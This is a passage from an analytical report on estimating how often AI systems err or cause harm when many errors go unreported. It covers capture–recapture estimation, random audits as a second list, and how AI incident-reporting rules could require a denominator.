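Researchers could correct the human crash rate because earlier studies had estimated how many crashes go unreported. No such estimate exists for most AI systems. Capture–recapture can produce one from two incomplete lists of the same events. Ecologists invented the method to count wild animals. To count the fish in a lake, they tag and release one catch, then check what share of a later catch has tags.

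Suppose users report 300 of the assistant's errors in a month. The operator also audits a random 1% of its 1,000,000 conversations and finds 200 errors, three of which users had reported. Users therefore reported 3 of these 200 errors, or 1.5%. If they reported the same share of all errors, their 300 reports stand for 300/0.015 = 20,000 errors. With n₁ events on one list, n₂ on the other and m on both, the general formula is

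total = n₁ × n₂ / m

which here is 300 × 200 / 3 = 20,000.

The formula assumes that whether an event is on one list does not affect its chance of being on the other. A random audit guarantees this, but analysts often have to use two lists that both depend on people reporting events.

Suppose the operator has no audit and uses errors that people post about online as its second list. Of the 20,000 errors, 2,000 are obvious and 18,000 are subtle. Users report 10% of the obvious errors and 1% of the subtle ones, and online posts cover the same percentages, independently of the reports. Each list then contains 200 + 180 = 380 errors. About 20 obvious errors and two subtle ones appear on both lists, so the formula gives 380 × 380 / 22, or about 6,600, a third of the true number. If nobody ever noticed a subtle error, the formula would give 2,000, the number of obvious errors.

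Lists can also overlap too little, which makes the estimate too high. This happens if people who get a refund after complaining privately don't bother to post about the error. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes both directions of bias and predicts too much overlap in hospital data, because the doctors who record a diagnosis are often the ones who notify the other registers. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* gives a similar example from Norway. When the police and the labour inspectorate hear of a death at work, the doctor who examines the body has probably heard about the accident too.

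We can't tell from two lists alone whether they are independent. In Ren and colleagues' data on 903 medical devices, the FDA's database had entries for 52, the European notices covered 41, and 16 were in both. Assuming independence, the formula gives 52 × 41 / 16, or about 133 devices with reportable problems. But the same counts could also arise if all 903 devices had problems and widely sold ones were much more likely to appear in both sources. In that case, independent lists would have shared only about two devices, and the other 14 would be due to dependence.

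The French review recommends using at least three sources, which lets an analyst estimate how strongly pairs of lists depend on each other. This helps account for doctors who notify two registers, but not for errors that users never notice, because a third voluntary list would miss those too.

### Using a random audit as the second list

A random audit avoids this problem because it catches subtle errors as readily as obvious ones. It also makes the overlap unnecessary, since the operator knows that it audited 1% of conversations and doesn't have to estimate the audit's coverage from three shared errors.

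Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts*, describe the resulting method, which they developed to count patients whose cancer had returned. It takes the reported events as known and uses the audit only to estimate the unreported ones:

total = reported errors + (unreported errors found by the audit) / (share audited)

Of the 200 errors in the audit, 197 were unreported, so the estimated total is 300 + 197/0.01 = 20,000. The standard error is about 1,400 errors, compared with about 11,400 for the older formula on the same data. One more error found in both the audit and the reports would have changed the older formula's estimate from 20,000 to 15,000.

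The audit alone would also have given 200/0.01 = 20,000, with almost the same standard error of 1,400. Adding the reports hardly helped because users had reported so few of the errors. If users report a share r of all errors, adding their reports improves the estimate about as much as multiplying the size of the audit by 1/(1 − r). Here r is 1.5%, so the 300 reports help about as much as adding 150 checks to the 10,000 in the audit. At 50%, the reports would be worth a second audit of the same size, and at 90% they would make the audit almost ten times as informative. Reports are therefore worth adding for events that are usually reported, such as crashes with injuries, but not for a chatbot's false answers.

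The calculation so far assumes that every report is correct. If some are not, the operator has to multiply the number of complaints by the share that are real errors, which it can estimate from the complaints that fall into the audit. With 600 complaints, about six would be audited. If reviewers confirm three of them, the total is 600 × 0.5 + 197/0.01, which is again 20,000. Six cases give only a rough estimate of the share, but this hardly matters when complaints contribute so little to the total.

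Mistakes by the auditors matter much more. If they miss half of the errors, the estimated number of unreported errors halves. In *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance*, Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extend the method to imperfect tests by correcting each list with the test's known sensitivity and specificity. They also advise drawing the random sample after voluntary reporting has ended. Otherwise, a student who knows that the university will test her next week may not take a voluntary test today, and the two lists would no longer be independent.

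### Would reporting duties produce a rate?

Three existing duties cover AI systems discussed in this section. Only one of them comes with a denominator.

| Duty | Events that companies must report | Use that they must report |
|---|---|---|
| FDA rules for medical devices | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | None |
| NHTSA's order on automated cars | Crashes above a threshold | None |
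| California's rules for testing self-driving cars | All collisions | Miles driven, once a year |

Even with a denominator, a change in reporting rules can look like a change in safety. In June 2025 NHTSA raised its damage threshold for reporting minor crashes, bringing it closer to the one for human drivers. This will make later comparisons with human drivers easier, but a chart of raw crash reports spanning that date would show a drop even if the cars drove as before.

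In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended a system for reporting harmful events that occur after general-purpose models are released. They argue that even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every serious harm, so governments need to learn about the harms that occur in practice. They also say that reporting thresholds should follow from the policy's goals. A regulator that wants early warning of new dangers doesn't need a denominator, since a single well-described incident may be enough to act on, but a regulator that wants to know whether a model is getting safer does need one.

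Mandatory risk disclosures to investors are even less useful for estimating how often a system causes harm. *Whose Risks Count?* checked only whether a company's filings mentioned the type of risk behind an incident, and a company can mention a risk without saying how often it has occurred. When filings didn't mention the risk, the study couldn't show whether the incident had cost the company nothing or the company had kept quiet about the cost.

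Requiring companies to report every known harm can also make those that look hardest for harms appear worse than the rest. Suppose a law requires the assistant's operator to report all the serious errors it knows about. If it relies only on its users to find them, it reports 300. If it also audits 1% of conversations, it reports 497, and if it audits 10%, it reports about 2,270. The assistant makes the same number of serious errors in all three cases, but the operator reports more than seven times as many when it audits 10% of conversations as when it audits none. Companies that expect the public to compare these totals have a reason not to audit.

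Fear of penalties can make companies report more. IIHS thinks that driverless-car companies are more likely than ordinary drivers to report every crash that qualifies, because breaking the rules could threaten their business. The threat of penalties works for crashes because they leave a damaged car and often a witness. It would work less well for a chatbot's errors, because a company can't be punished for failing to report an error that nobody has noticed.

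A reporting rule could remove the penalty for auditing by requiring the operator to report how many conversations took place, how many it selected at random and checked, and how many serious errors it found among those. Auditing 1% would give 200 errors in 10,000 checks, and auditing 10% would give 2,000 in 100,000. Both give an estimated error rate of 2%, but the larger audit gives the operator a narrower interval. The regulator could then have outside experts recheck a random sample of the audited conversations, including those the operator had marked as free of errors.
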